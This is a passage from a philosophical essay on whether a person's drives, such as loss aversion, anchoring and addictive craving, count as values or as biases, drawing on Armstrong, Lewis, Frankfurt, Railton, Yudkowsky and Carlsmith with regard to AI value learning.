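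He also gave an everyday example where simplicity does seem to work. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, makes sure people see him giving, and picks ineffective charities. We can explain each of these separately as a failure to act on his concern, or we can say that he wants people to think he cares. Both accounts fit, but the second needs far fewer excuses, and most of us would believe it. This is probably the realist's best evidence, because people do catch one another out this way. However, both accounts assume that the man is fairly competent and that people often want to look good, so the example shows that simplicity can help us choose between two ordinary explanations, not that it can help us find one from scratch.

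### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong was not especially worried about the degenerate pairs, since two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs that are almost as bad would still fit, and excluding those would take more information. By the time we had excluded them all, he said, we would have more or less defined the sensible pair by hand. This is a problem only if the bad pairs are simpler than the sensible one, and Kokotajlo disputed that they are.

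Armstrong compared planner-reward pairs to compressed files to show that the degenerate pairs are simpler. One file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the person's policy. Another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, very detailed one, which shows how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. The second file has to be larger unless there is an easy way to work out the second picture from the first. The degenerate pairs avoid this extra size because their second picture is blank or uniform. The automaton and the flawless gambler never fall short, and the gambler with reversed wants falls short by the same amount every time.

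Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question. If the shortest description of the policy already consists of a planner and a reward, the second picture takes almost no extra description. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought the lack of a known simple way to read off the biases was evidence against it. This is only weak evidence, because nobody has a short program for a whole human policy either, so we would not expect anyone to have read the biases off one.

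They also disagreed about the reversed pair, (−p, −R). Kokotajlo said that if this pair shows simplicity fails as a guide to people, it shows simplicity fails everywhere, because we can give any theory a pair of reversals that cancel out. Armstrong replied that simplicity plainly works in other fields, so the case of people must be different. Such reversals are usually harmless in physics. If physicists swapped the words "positive" and "negative" for every electric charge, they would still predict everything correctly, including what would have happened in experiments they didn't run. But a helper who swaps what a person wants with what they dread will do terrible harm.

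A commenter under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* offered the realist an answer to the reversal. Temperature is real, but the numbers we give it can rise or fall as things get hotter. On Anders Celsius's original scale, water froze at 100 and boiled at 0. The commenter argued that a reward function is such a scale, so proving that many scales fit a person does not prove that the person has no preferences. A helper should try to satisfy the preferences, just as someone heating a room should make it warmer rather than make a number go up.

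The analogy works only if something other than the scale distinguishes wanting from dreading. With temperature, heat flows from the hotter object to the colder one, whichever way the scale is numbered. For people, the commenter suggested that some states of mind feel good and others feel bad, and that a sufficiently intelligent outsider could learn which. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs cannot rule this out because their notation does not include feelings. The suggestion is reasonable for agony but helps much less with the gambler, who may feel bad about losing $100 and still be wrong to base the decision on that feeling.

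Armstrong's deeper objection was that the pair is a stance we take, not a fact about the person. The sensible account seems simple to us because we evolved to understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning for the same reason, although anger is far more complicated than electromagnetism. An artificial intelligence without our kind of empathy could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong added that "it would not be wrong". The point about empathy is serious for realists, because it explains why their favoured account would seem obviously simplest whether or not it was. It does not show that the account is false, since we may have evolved empathy for other people because it is a roughly accurate way to understand them.

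Other commenters thought Kokotajlo had missed a difference between physics and people. One commenter would expect a simple set of laws to work because the universe actually runs on simple laws, but would be astonished if humans actually had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Another pointed out that the laws of physics apply repeatedly, with each moment as an input and the next as an output, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of the same laws at work. A person has a single policy, and we would need to see the same planner working with different rewards to separate the planner from the reward.

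Other people's choices don't provide those examples. Suppose that Ann weighs losses twice as heavily as gains when she chooses, Ben weighs them equally, and both have the same planner, which multiplies losses by b. If b is 1, Ann cares twice as much about losing a dollar as gaining one, and Ben cares equally about both. If b is 2, Ann cares equally about both, and Ben cares half as much about losing a dollar as gaining one. We can infer from their choices that Ann minds losses twice as much as Ben does only if we assume that they share a planner, and even then we can't infer how much either of them minds losses.

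Kokotajlo ended up closer to Armstrong than his objection suggests. He expected better theories of the brain to describe many components instead of one planner and one reward, and he expected that people would have to argue about which components a helper should serve and which it should correct.

### What it takes to make sense of Karl

The philosopher David Lewis had worked on a similar problem decades earlier, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means by his words. Lewis mainly wanted to understand how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, and was less interested in how this person might find out.

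Lewis answered that ordinary people share a rough theory of how beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together, and that having a desire means having something that fits this theory well enough. The theory constrains any account of Karl in several ways, two of which matter here. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, he should believe and want roughly what he ought to by our own standards, with allowances for the life he has led. If Karl's evidence would have misled us too, we should attribute the mistake to him.

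Donald Davidson also made charity central to his work, applying it to language. In his *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), an interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time, just as an observer of choices has to infer planners and rewards together. Davidson fixed one unknown to find the other by assuming that people are mostly consistent and mostly right.

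Lewis later showed why charity, or something like it, is necessary. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis considered what happens if we require only that Karl's beliefs and values fit his behaviour. Imagine two possible worlds that are identical in everything Karl will ever see or do. In one of them, strangers he will never hear of live well, and in the other they suffer. On an ordinary account of Karl, he gives the pleasant world a probability of 9% and a value of +10, and the nasty world a probability of 1% and a value of −10. Together the two worlds have a probability of 10% and an average value of

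(0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10)) ÷ 0.10 = 8.

If we swap the two worlds' numbers, Karl thinks the strangers are probably suffering, and he is delighted about it. The total is still 10% and the average is still 8. Karl's choices depend only on these two figures, so he behaves exactly as before. Lewis concluded that without further constraints we should expect "radical indeterminacy of interpretation". He reached a result similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's more than thirty years before them, and he took it as a reason to add constraints.

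The constraints Lewis added favour wants that are reasonable and not too contrived. For instance, we should take Karl to want a long life, rather than to want a long life only if he wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was. Lewis used the same approach to answer Kripke's sceptic about addition. A person can intend to follow the bizarre rule that gives 5 for large numbers, but has to do something to show it, such as deciding to tease philosophers. Otherwise, we should take the person to intend ordinary addition.

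These constraints look like normative assumptions in Armstrong's sense. Lewis held that they are part of what it is to want something, and he denied that they were either a discovery made by observing people or a bold guess made without evidence. Someone who says that Karl loves the suffering of strangers, based only on the swapped numbers, no longer means by "want" what the rest of us mean.

Whether this makes wants factual depends partly on whose version we consider. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as holding that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without applying norms of coherence and rationality. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that readers often confuse this view with Lewis's. For Davidson, having certain beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in that way. Lewis called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires"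 and took them to be inner states that cause behaviour. On his view, the principles of interpretation help to describe what such a state normally does, and whether anything in Karl's brain fits that description is a question of fact. Lewis also required only that people be more rational than not, which leaves plenty of room for bias.

Lewis also explained how a mental state can go wrong without becoming a different state. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he described a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain electrical state means that a certain number is in register 17. If a factory fault keeps the state from having its usual effects in one calculator, we still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in calculators of this model. In the same way, what Karl's brain states amount to depends on what they normally do in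 human beings, and Karl may be an exception.

This makes sense of errors that are peculiar to one person. It is less useful for loss aversion, which most people share, because a drive that is normal for human beings cannot be a fault by comparison with other people. Lewis's other constraints give different answers about the gambler. If Karl refuses to risk $100 to win $150, the Rationalization Principle favours the view that he cares twice as much about losses as about gains, since that gives him a good reason to refuse. Under Charity, we attribute to him the values we would have in his place, so whether we call his refusal a mistake depends on how much we would hate losing the money ourselves. People who already disagreed about loss aversion will therefore still disagree.

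Lewis expected cases like this, in which no account satisfies every constraint and several compromises are equally good. His example was "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". Where the best accounts conflict, he said, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate, and we may credit him only with what all of them agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them attributes to him. But Lewis refused to accept that two very different accounts could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, admitting that it was a matter of faith. Lewis therefore gives realists a good reason to say that people do not secretly love being burned, but leaves open the possibility that no fact settles whether the gambler is making a mistake.

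### Where the random number goes in

If wants are inner states, we should be able to learn more by looking inside. Armstrong tried this with a model of anchoring in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. A person hears a random whole number n between 0 and 99 and then says how much they would pay for an object X. The price is

H(n, X) = ¾V(X) + ¼n,

where V(X) is what the object would be worth to them if the number had no effect. V is the average of three figures, each of which comes from a different module in the mind. One estimates how much the person needs the object, another registers how they feel on seeing it, and the third compares it with similar objects.

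Suppose the modules assign a bottle of wine values of $20, $40 and $30, so V is $30. After hearing 10, the person will pay $22.50 + $2.50 = $25. After hearing 90, they will pay $22.50 + $22.50 = $45. If the bottle costs $40 and the person heard 90, a helper who regards anchoring as a bias should talk them out of buying it, because it is worth only $30 to them, while a helper who regards anchoring as a taste should let them buy it.

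Armstrong considered four ways of wiring the number into this system. In two of them, it enters through the modules for need and similarity. A random number has no bearing on how much wine someone needs or what similar bottles are worth, so its influence looks like noise. In another, the number enters through the emotion module, which suggests, at least weakly, that people enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. That is an odd taste, but it would be unsurprising for a scream to have an emotional effect, and perhaps a number can too. Armstrong thought the remaining wiring was uninformative. That would make sense if, for example, the number joined the price only after the three modules had finished, because we then couldn't use any module's function to judge whether the number belonged there.

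The labels on the modules matter, since swapping "emotion" and "similarity" would reverse the verdict. Armstrong proposed finding the modules from the structure of the system and then naming them by what they do on other occasions. If one always calls up memories of similar objects, it is the similarity module. Neuroscientists assign functions to parts of the brain in this way. The realist can then say that a module that estimates need on every other occasion is making an error when a random number moves its estimate, much as a compass is wrong next to a magnet.

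A commenter doubted that we would need to look inside, because the four wirings should produce different behaviour under the right tests. For instance, we might check whether the number also changes the person's estimate of how many bottles they need for a party. Armstrong agreed that this would work in such a tidy model, but said a few extra connections between the modules would make it much harder. He wanted to use brain scans alongside behaviour because real observers can't run every possible test.

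He still thought an assumption was necessary. The original theorem treats two procedures as the same planner if they always turn the same reward into the same behaviour. When we look inside we can tell such procedures apart, but for any reward there is still some procedure that turns it into what the person does. To call anchoring a bias, we have to add a rule, such as one that identifies irrelevant inputs to the need and similarity modules and assigns them to the planner. Armstrong found this philosophically unsatisfactory, because the only reason he could give for the rule was that it produced the right answer in this case. (His next post tried to do better by letting the agent model itself.)

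Another commenter asked whether this was any different from declaring that the emotion module is the person's true reward and everything else is the planner. The question is fair, because the diagrams show which parts of the mind the number affects, and we then use our own opinion to decide which parts express what the person cares about. That is easy for the need module, since few people want to be wrong about how much wine they need. It is harder for the emotion module, because someone might feel warmly towards a bottle because they have just heard the number 90, learn why, and decide that the feeling is no reason to spend $40.

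### Wanting without liking

Real brains have more than one candidate for a reward, as Kokotajlo expected. Since the late 1980s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain uses largely separate systems to produce the pull towards a reward and the pleasure of getting it. They call these processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because they can occur without conscious desire or enjoyment.

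Researchers measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In a study published in 1998, Berridge and Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains involved in reward. Rats with this kind of damage will starve next to a pile of food unless someone feeds them. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, they licked their lips as normal. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted sugar.

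In a more recent and stranger experiment, Shelley Warlow and colleagues (2020) used light to activate cells in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, when rats encountered a rod that gave them an electric shock. The rats repeatedly returned to the rod and shocked themselves. They are as clear an example as any of animals wanting something they had no good reason to want.

The separation between wanting and liking is well established for sweet tastes in rodents but less certain for the full range of human pleasures. Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids, or a placebo. Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial expressions when they received rewards they liked. The dopamine result is roughly what the animal studies would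 lead us to expect, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Music may work differently, since Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that 27 listeners enjoyed it more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it.

Robinson and Berridge, who reviewed their theory in 2025 after thirty years of research, apply it mainly to addiction. They propose that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system over-respond to anything associated with the drug. The sight of a needle or a familiar street corner then triggers a strong craving, which may last for years after the person stops, even if the drug gives them little pleasure. If this is right, the craving has its own cause in the brain, separate from the drug's pleasure and the person's plans for their life. That supports the realist's claim that a mind has real parts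 that can conflict.

Wanting something more than you like it is not a bias by definition, because people care about more than pleasure. Parents get up at night for a crying baby, and climbers go back to mountains that made them miserable. Even in rats, a gap between wanting and liking is not always a mistake. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although the water had always tasted disgusting to them. They were right to want the salt, because they now needed it.

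Pleasure is also a doubtful guide in the opposite case, when people like what they want. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette as much as they crave it and still wish they could stop. The match between wanting and liking doesn't show that the wish to stop is the mistake. A helper who hands over another cigarette because the smoker will enjoy it has already decided, on grounds other than a brain scan, that enjoyment matters more than the wish to quit.

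## The case that a person's own considered view settles the question

On a third view, a drive is a value if the person endorses it, or would after informed and careful thought, and a bias if they would disown it. A smoker who enjoys every cigarette but still wishes to quit would rather not have the drive to smoke, so on this view that drive is a bias. Patterns of choice and brain scans matter only as evidence of what the person would accept in themselves.

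This view and the realist's can give different answers. Consider the man who gives to the poor only when people are watching. Suppose someone persuades him that he does it to be admired, and he is ashamed and resolves to give more, anonymously. If his own considered view decides the matter, concern for the poor is his value and vanity interferes with it, even though vanity explains almost everything he has done so far.

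### Two addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known form in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. He was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

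Frankfurt's unwilling addict, in Rostbøll's account, hates being addicted. This addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the second desire. If the addict gives in to the craving, they can say that the force behind the act was not their own. The willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. According to the university guide *Frankfurt's Theory*, this addict would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who has no preference about which desire they act on.

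If a person's own stance decides the matter, the craving is a bias in the unwilling addict, a value in the willing one, and neither in the wanton, even if all three take the same drug in the same doses. The last result is awkward because Frankfurt counted animals and small children as wantons, so we could not say that a rat is making a mistake when it keeps returning to an electrified rod.

T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire may be truly part of us because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, whether or not we adopted it freely. So the willing addict's craving may really be theirs, even though they couldn't stop if they wanted to. Nobody chooses loss aversion either, but a person can still endorse a drive they were born with.

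Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, held that a desire gives a person "a problem", namely whether to identify with the desire or reject it. Many philosophers think instead that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. Frankfurt imagined a loving father who feels a sudden impulse to shoot his son. Since the father rejects the impulse, it has no place at all among his priorities. It would be absurd to say that he has a small reason to fire, which his reasons for wanting the boy alive happen to outweigh. In the same way, if the gambler rejected the extra weight on losses, a helper should count losses once, rather than one and a half times as a compromise.

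Frankfurt also distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing that desire, but someone who cares about something wants to go on wanting it. If the gambler were offered a harmless pill that would make a lost dollar matter no more to them than a gained one, their choice would suggest whether they care about the extra weight they give to losses. A gambler who would happily take the pill does not care about that weight in Frankfurt's sense, but one who would refuse for fear of becoming reckless with the family's savings probably does.

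Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the unwilling addict's craving can be alien to him, so can his wish to be rid of it. To show that the wish is his own, we would need a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person ends this regress by making a "decisive commitment" to one desire. Watson called this arbitrary, since it seemed to mean only that the person refuses to continue the series. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later admitted his account of such a commitment was "terribly obscure".

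A desire about one's own desires (a second-order desire) is not always the one to trust. A man whose parents taught him that painting is frivolous may wish he had no urge to paint, and his friends may reasonably think that the urge is more truly his than the wish, which he got from his parents. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) includes a note on a related objection from the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith argued that if reasons come from desires, there is no good ground for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest.

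Frankfurt's eventual answer was wholeheartedness, which Greenspan describes as a way of stopping the regress. People are wholehearted when nothing in them, at any level, opposes the stance they have taken, so they don't need a higher-level stance to settle a conflict. This works well for the father, whose revulsion at his impulse is complete, but it doesn't help someone who is divided at every level.

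A person's considered view also leaves out drives they have never noticed. Frankfurt says that we identify with most of what goes on in our minds by default. But a shopper who has never heard of anchoring can hardly have consented to it. To class anchoring as a bias, we need to know what the shopper would say about it if they knew about it, or find signs that they already treat it as a fault.

### Self-models and self-protection

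Armstrong looked for such signs in the second of his *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* posts. The shopper whose three modules value a bottle of wine at $30 will pay $45 after hearing the number 90. Armstrong supposed that such a shopper, planning ahead, would predict paying $30, without accounting for the number. The prediction is wrong, but Armstrong thought $30 could still be what the shopper values the wine at, in which case we can dismiss the other $15 as the effect of a bias.

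The absence of a drive from someone's description of themselves is, by itself, weak evidence that they would reject it, because people often leave out drives they would accept if they knew about them. Someone who thinks of themselves as a loner may be miserable without company, and may decide to see more of their friends when they realize this.

Armstrong's case of the agent who blocks its future self from seeing the number is stronger, since the agent knows about the drive and acts against it. People do something similar when they leave their credit cards at home. But people can also act this way against their better feelings. A man who crosses the street to avoid a beggar, knowing he would give her money if they came face to face, is fighting his own generosity. We could call that generosity a bias only if he would still want to be rid of it after thinking it over, and he might instead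 be ashamed of crossing the street.

Armstrong said that these arguments had a philosophical justification, unlike his earlier appeal to brain modules, because the line between value and bias now came from the agent. But the line is still a normative assumption, because blocking the number is only more behaviour.

### What regret can establish

People also disown their drives afterward, when they regret what happened. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposed treating feelings and expressions of regret as information about a person's true reward, and built a small model to test how much an observer could learn from them.

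Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. Afterwards they say either that they are happy with the gift or that they are unhappy with it. Four numbers describe what they want:

- α is how much more they want the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much more they want to say "happy" than "unhappy", whatever they receive.
- γ is an addition to β that applies only after the sword.
- δ is an addition to β that applies only after the iPhone.

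Saying "happy" is therefore worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy" after the sword, and β + δ more after the iPhone. Either figure can be negative, because the two remarks are mere noises in the model and a person might enjoy making either one for its own sake.

Suppose the person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. If their planner is fully rational, they said what they most wanted to say each time, so β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, which we can write as

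γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

If their planner is fully anti-rational, they always do what they least want, and the signs turn round:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

Neither condition includes α. The person did not choose the gift, so nothing they did reveals which one they wanted. The assumption about regret supplies this missing information. If complaints about the iPhone are informative, the person wants the sword at least as much, and α ≥ 0.

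This is real progress, but it does not reveal whether the person is rational. Both of these people pass every test so far:

| | Rational person | Anti-rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the sword (α) | +5 | +5 |
| Value of saying "happy" after the sword (β + γ) | +1 | −1 |
| Value of saying "happy" after the iPhone (β + δ) | −1 | +1 |
| How they choose what to say | Whatever they want most | Whatever they want least |
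| What they say after the sword | "Happy" | "Happy" |
| What they say after the iPhone | "Unhappy" | "Unhappy" |

The person on the right wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but bungles the lie every time and so tells the truth. Even perfectly accurate regret therefore doesn't rule out this reading. An observer can learn from the regret which gift the person wanted, but not how they turn wants into actions.

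Now suppose the person can act to get or avoid the gift. If they work to get the sword and then say they wanted it, they look rational. If they work to avoid it and then say they wanted it, they look anti-rational. An observer could still suppose that the person is competent at getting gifts but perverse when speaking, or the other way round. But such a mixed planner is more complicated than a single rational one, and the explanation becomes more contrived the more often the person's efforts match their words. The preference for simple explanations now helps, because the regret assumption has already fixed what the person wants.

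Armstrong conceded that regret is good evidence only in some contexts. Someone who has just opened a present from a beloved but formal aunt, for example, will say they are happy with it whatever it is. Armstrong also conceded that simplicity again loses much of its force once we need a complicated list of those contexts. One could ask people whether their regret on a given occasion was genuine, then assume their answers are true. A commenter raised the possibility that someone might regret every choice they make, in which case we could learn nothing from their regret. Armstrong also warned against relying on regret alone, since this might produce a machine that minimises regret instead of giving people what they want.

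The gambler's case shows another limit. If the gambler takes the bet and loses $100, they will probably wish they had refused. If they refuse and then see the coin come up heads, they may wish they had taken it. Their regret depends on how the coin lands, so it is little evidence of whether refusing was wise. We would need to know what they think of the policy of refusing such bets, once they have calmed down and understood it.

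### The advice of a better-informed self

Several philosophers have tried to say exactly what calming down and understanding would involve. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) takes an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he sets aside what A+ wants for itself. This is sensible because A+ may not need what A needs. A traveller who knows every street has no use for a map, but would want a lost version of themselves to have one.

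On this account, what is good for A is a matter of fact, although it depends on A. The review in Metapsychology stresses that what A+ would want results from A's actual dispositions. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, rejects the analysis but also describes it as making a person's good a matter of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the gambler's A+ would want the gambler to take the bet, refusing is a mistake even if the gambler never finds out.

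Lewis, whose principles for interpreting Karl appeared in the last section, proposed something similar for values in general. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He listed the questions this raises, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. In the same symposium, Smith (1989) gave a dispositional theory of what is right, and thought such a theory was best built on a theory of value like Lewis's.

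David Enoch asked in 2005 why the ideal conditions should matter. In his central analogy, which Sobel quotes, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery to keep it accurate, because there is a right time whatever the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong, and you would have no reason to charge it. Likewise, Enoch argued, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if they are a guide to something that is valuable independently of them. If the desires are what make things valuable, improving them looks like a way to get the answers we already wanted. Yet without the improvements, the theory implies that whatever people want in ignorance is valuable.

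Sobel replied that what a person wants can differ from what they would actually get. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart when the two of them are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. If she had accurate information, her desires would be about the marriage she would actually have. Sobel compared this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person rinse their mouth between flavours and change the order of the scoops, and they can do this without any idea which flavour the person will prefer.

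Enoch was not persuaded and replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer seems right, though incomplete. It gives the gambler's helper a good reason to explain how losing $100 would feel and how soon the feeling would pass. If the gambler expected to brood for a month but would forget the loss within days, the refusal rested on a bad forecast. Sobel's answer does not cover the gambler who knows exactly how both the loss and the gain would feel and is still torn.

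It is also doubtful whether anyone could have such complete knowledge. Between 1988 and 1995, Velleman, Connie Rosati, Loeb and Sobel himself each questioned whether a single person could know what all their possible lives would be like. Sobel gave the example of comparing all the first kisses you might have had. You would have to experience them one after another, and only the first would be a first kiss. Rosati doubted whether there is any one point of view from which a person could judge all their options. Sobel still thinks informed desire is the best available account of well-being, but he admits that these objections need an answer.

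### Extrapolating Fred

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a definition that a very powerful artificial intelligence could follow. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

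Yudkowsky extends this simple case to what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would also take into account which of their desires people want it to count. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. The machine finds in Fred's mind that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred really wants, for much the same reason that Frankfurt gives no weight to the father's impulse.

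Yudkowsky did not assume that this process always gives a clear result. He distinguished three ways in which it may fall short:

- Spread means that the process could end in several places, and nobody can predict which.
- Muddle means that the person contradicts themselves. They would complain if they got a banana and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

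Fred would accept a short-distance result, such as "you want box B", as soon as he heard it. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave options open where there is spread. He also thought that people should not extrapolate one another's wishes beyond what the other person would readily agree with, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering.

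### Who chooses the ideal?

Fred's box is easy because he has one clear goal and one false belief. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that most cases are different. He imagines a robot with the words "maximize paperclips" written in a special slot. We could make this robot cleverer while checking that the words in the slot stayed the same. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of feelings, habits and principles that the ideal self was meant to turn into a set of values. We therefore cannot tell a good way of idealising people from a bad one by checking whether it preserves their values, because their values are whatever the idealising produces.

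Some ways of changing a person's views are obviously bad, such as hitting them on the head, but others are harder to judge. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. They now think this would be a kind of brainwashing, but after reading the novel they would say it had opened their eyes. It is unclear whether their ideal self would have read it.

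One answer is that the ideal self should know everything, and so should have read it. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive standard, but a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its favourite world might consist of flickering patterns of light whose appeal it could not explain to us. It is not obvious why such a being should have authority over the person it grew out of. We would not normally decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain that size.

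Another answer is to let people choose how to be idealised, since the values are supposed to be theirs. But people disagree with themselves about how to be idealised too, and some would choose methods that locked in their present errors. We could ask them to choose as their ideal selves would, but then we need to know which ideal selves. We might instead accept any method that the person it produces approves of in hindsight. The novel passes that test, since the new egoist is glad to have read it. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", and finds that there is a case for more checking at every proposed stopping point. If ten copies of you are to think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a million? This is the same regress that Watson described, with ideal selves in place of higher desires.

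### The philosopher who takes heroin

The heroin-using philosopher from the 2018 exchange illustrates all of these difficulties. The commenter imagined them going back and forth on whether heroin serves what they want overall, even though the experience of taking it never changes. Introspection moves them one way, a philosophical argument moves them the other, and seeing their own brain scans may move them back. They can never be sure that they have finished changing their mind. The commenter thought a machine might use the view they would settle on after long thought, but noted that they might not settle. Armstrong agreed that this was one of the major issues.

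The philosopher already knows what heroin is like, so ignorance is not the main problem here. Someone who had never tried it might be missing a great pleasure, as its defenders would say, but trying it might also damage the judgement they needed to assess it. Carlsmith raises this problem with a machine that gives its users bliss. They come to see time in the machine as the highest good, and it is unclear whether they have discovered something or become addicted.

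Even if the philosopher does finish thinking, the same information could lead them to opposite conclusions, depending on the order in which they encounter it. If they see the scans first, and learn how a craving can outlive the pleasure that started it, they may come to distrust their fondness for the drug and dismiss later arguments for it as excuses. If they first read a persuasive defence of pleasure, they may take the same scans to show only how the brain goes about wanting good things, and continue to trust that fondness.

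The answer may also depend on the kind of ideal used. The philosopher might disown the craving when thinking calmly after a year without the drug, but embrace it with the pleasure vividly in mind. Many people would trust the calm judgment, but Carlsmith asks why it should count for more than one made in the grip of strong feeling. A longing for a child or for home may also be clearest when feelings are strong.

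The simplest response for someone who holds that considered views settle the matter is to accept that the philosopher's craving is neither a value nor a bias. This weakens their position less than it might seem, because it explains why only some drives are indeterminate, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems could not do. Hardly any reasonable ideal self would want a random number to set the price of their wine, or would want to enjoy being burned. Considered views can therefore classify those drives, but not this philosopher's craving for heroin. Loss aversion could go either way, depending on what people say when they reconsider it.

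A helper who needs an answer could instead stipulate one, for example that the philosopher's values are those they would report after a year of abstinence and with full information. We could carry out that rule, and it is clear, but a rule based on their report after a year of daily use would be just as clear. Whoever chooses between the rules therefore largely decides the answer. Yudkowsky saw the same danger on a larger scale. Programmers have to give the machine a first definition of what people want, which it then uses to find a better one, and different first definitions may lead to different final ones.

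The remaining option is to rely on what all the plausible ideal selves agree on. Carlsmith expects them to agree on a good deal. His possible selves may prefer different incomprehensible goods, but none wants to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats. The philosopher's ideal selves disagree about heroin, but all of them might want to avoid a fatal overdose and stay able to quit. If so, we can say with confidence that a drive to take reckless doses is a bias, while leaving the craving for ordinary doses unclassified.

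Yudkowsky tentatively suggested a version of this view that requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to destroy all of it.

Whether a person's ideal selves agree depends on which selves we include. A version of the philosopher that a dealer has persuaded might be happy with any dose, and if we count that version, the selves may disagree even about the overdose. We want to exclude it because the dealer's methods were not a fair way to change someone's mind. But that is a judgement about good and bad reflection, and defending it by appealing to what the philosopher's ideal selves think would be circular.

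Carlsmith doubts that even complete agreement would bind anyone. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this account, ideal selves are advisers, and at some point a person has to decide what to care about instead of trying to discover it. The philosopher could do this by giving up heroin and making sobriety part of who they are, and would then fight the craving. Until they decide, a helper can't find the answer by searching their mind, because there is no answer there yet.

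## The case for practical judgement without an underlying fact

A helper may have to act before the philosopher has decided about heroin. Armstrong thinks people can judge such cases well even though no fact about the person makes the judgement true. Similarly, no exact height makes someone tall, but a basketball coach looking for tall players can still judge badly. The coach might misread the tape measure, call one player tall and a taller one short, or use a standard that is too low for basketball.

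Someone sorting a person's drives into values and biases can be wrong about what that person feels or knows, treat two similar drives differently for no reason, or rely on assumptions the person would reject. A judgement that avoids these mistakes is a good one, and on this view there is no further fact for it to match.

### What people agree does not matter

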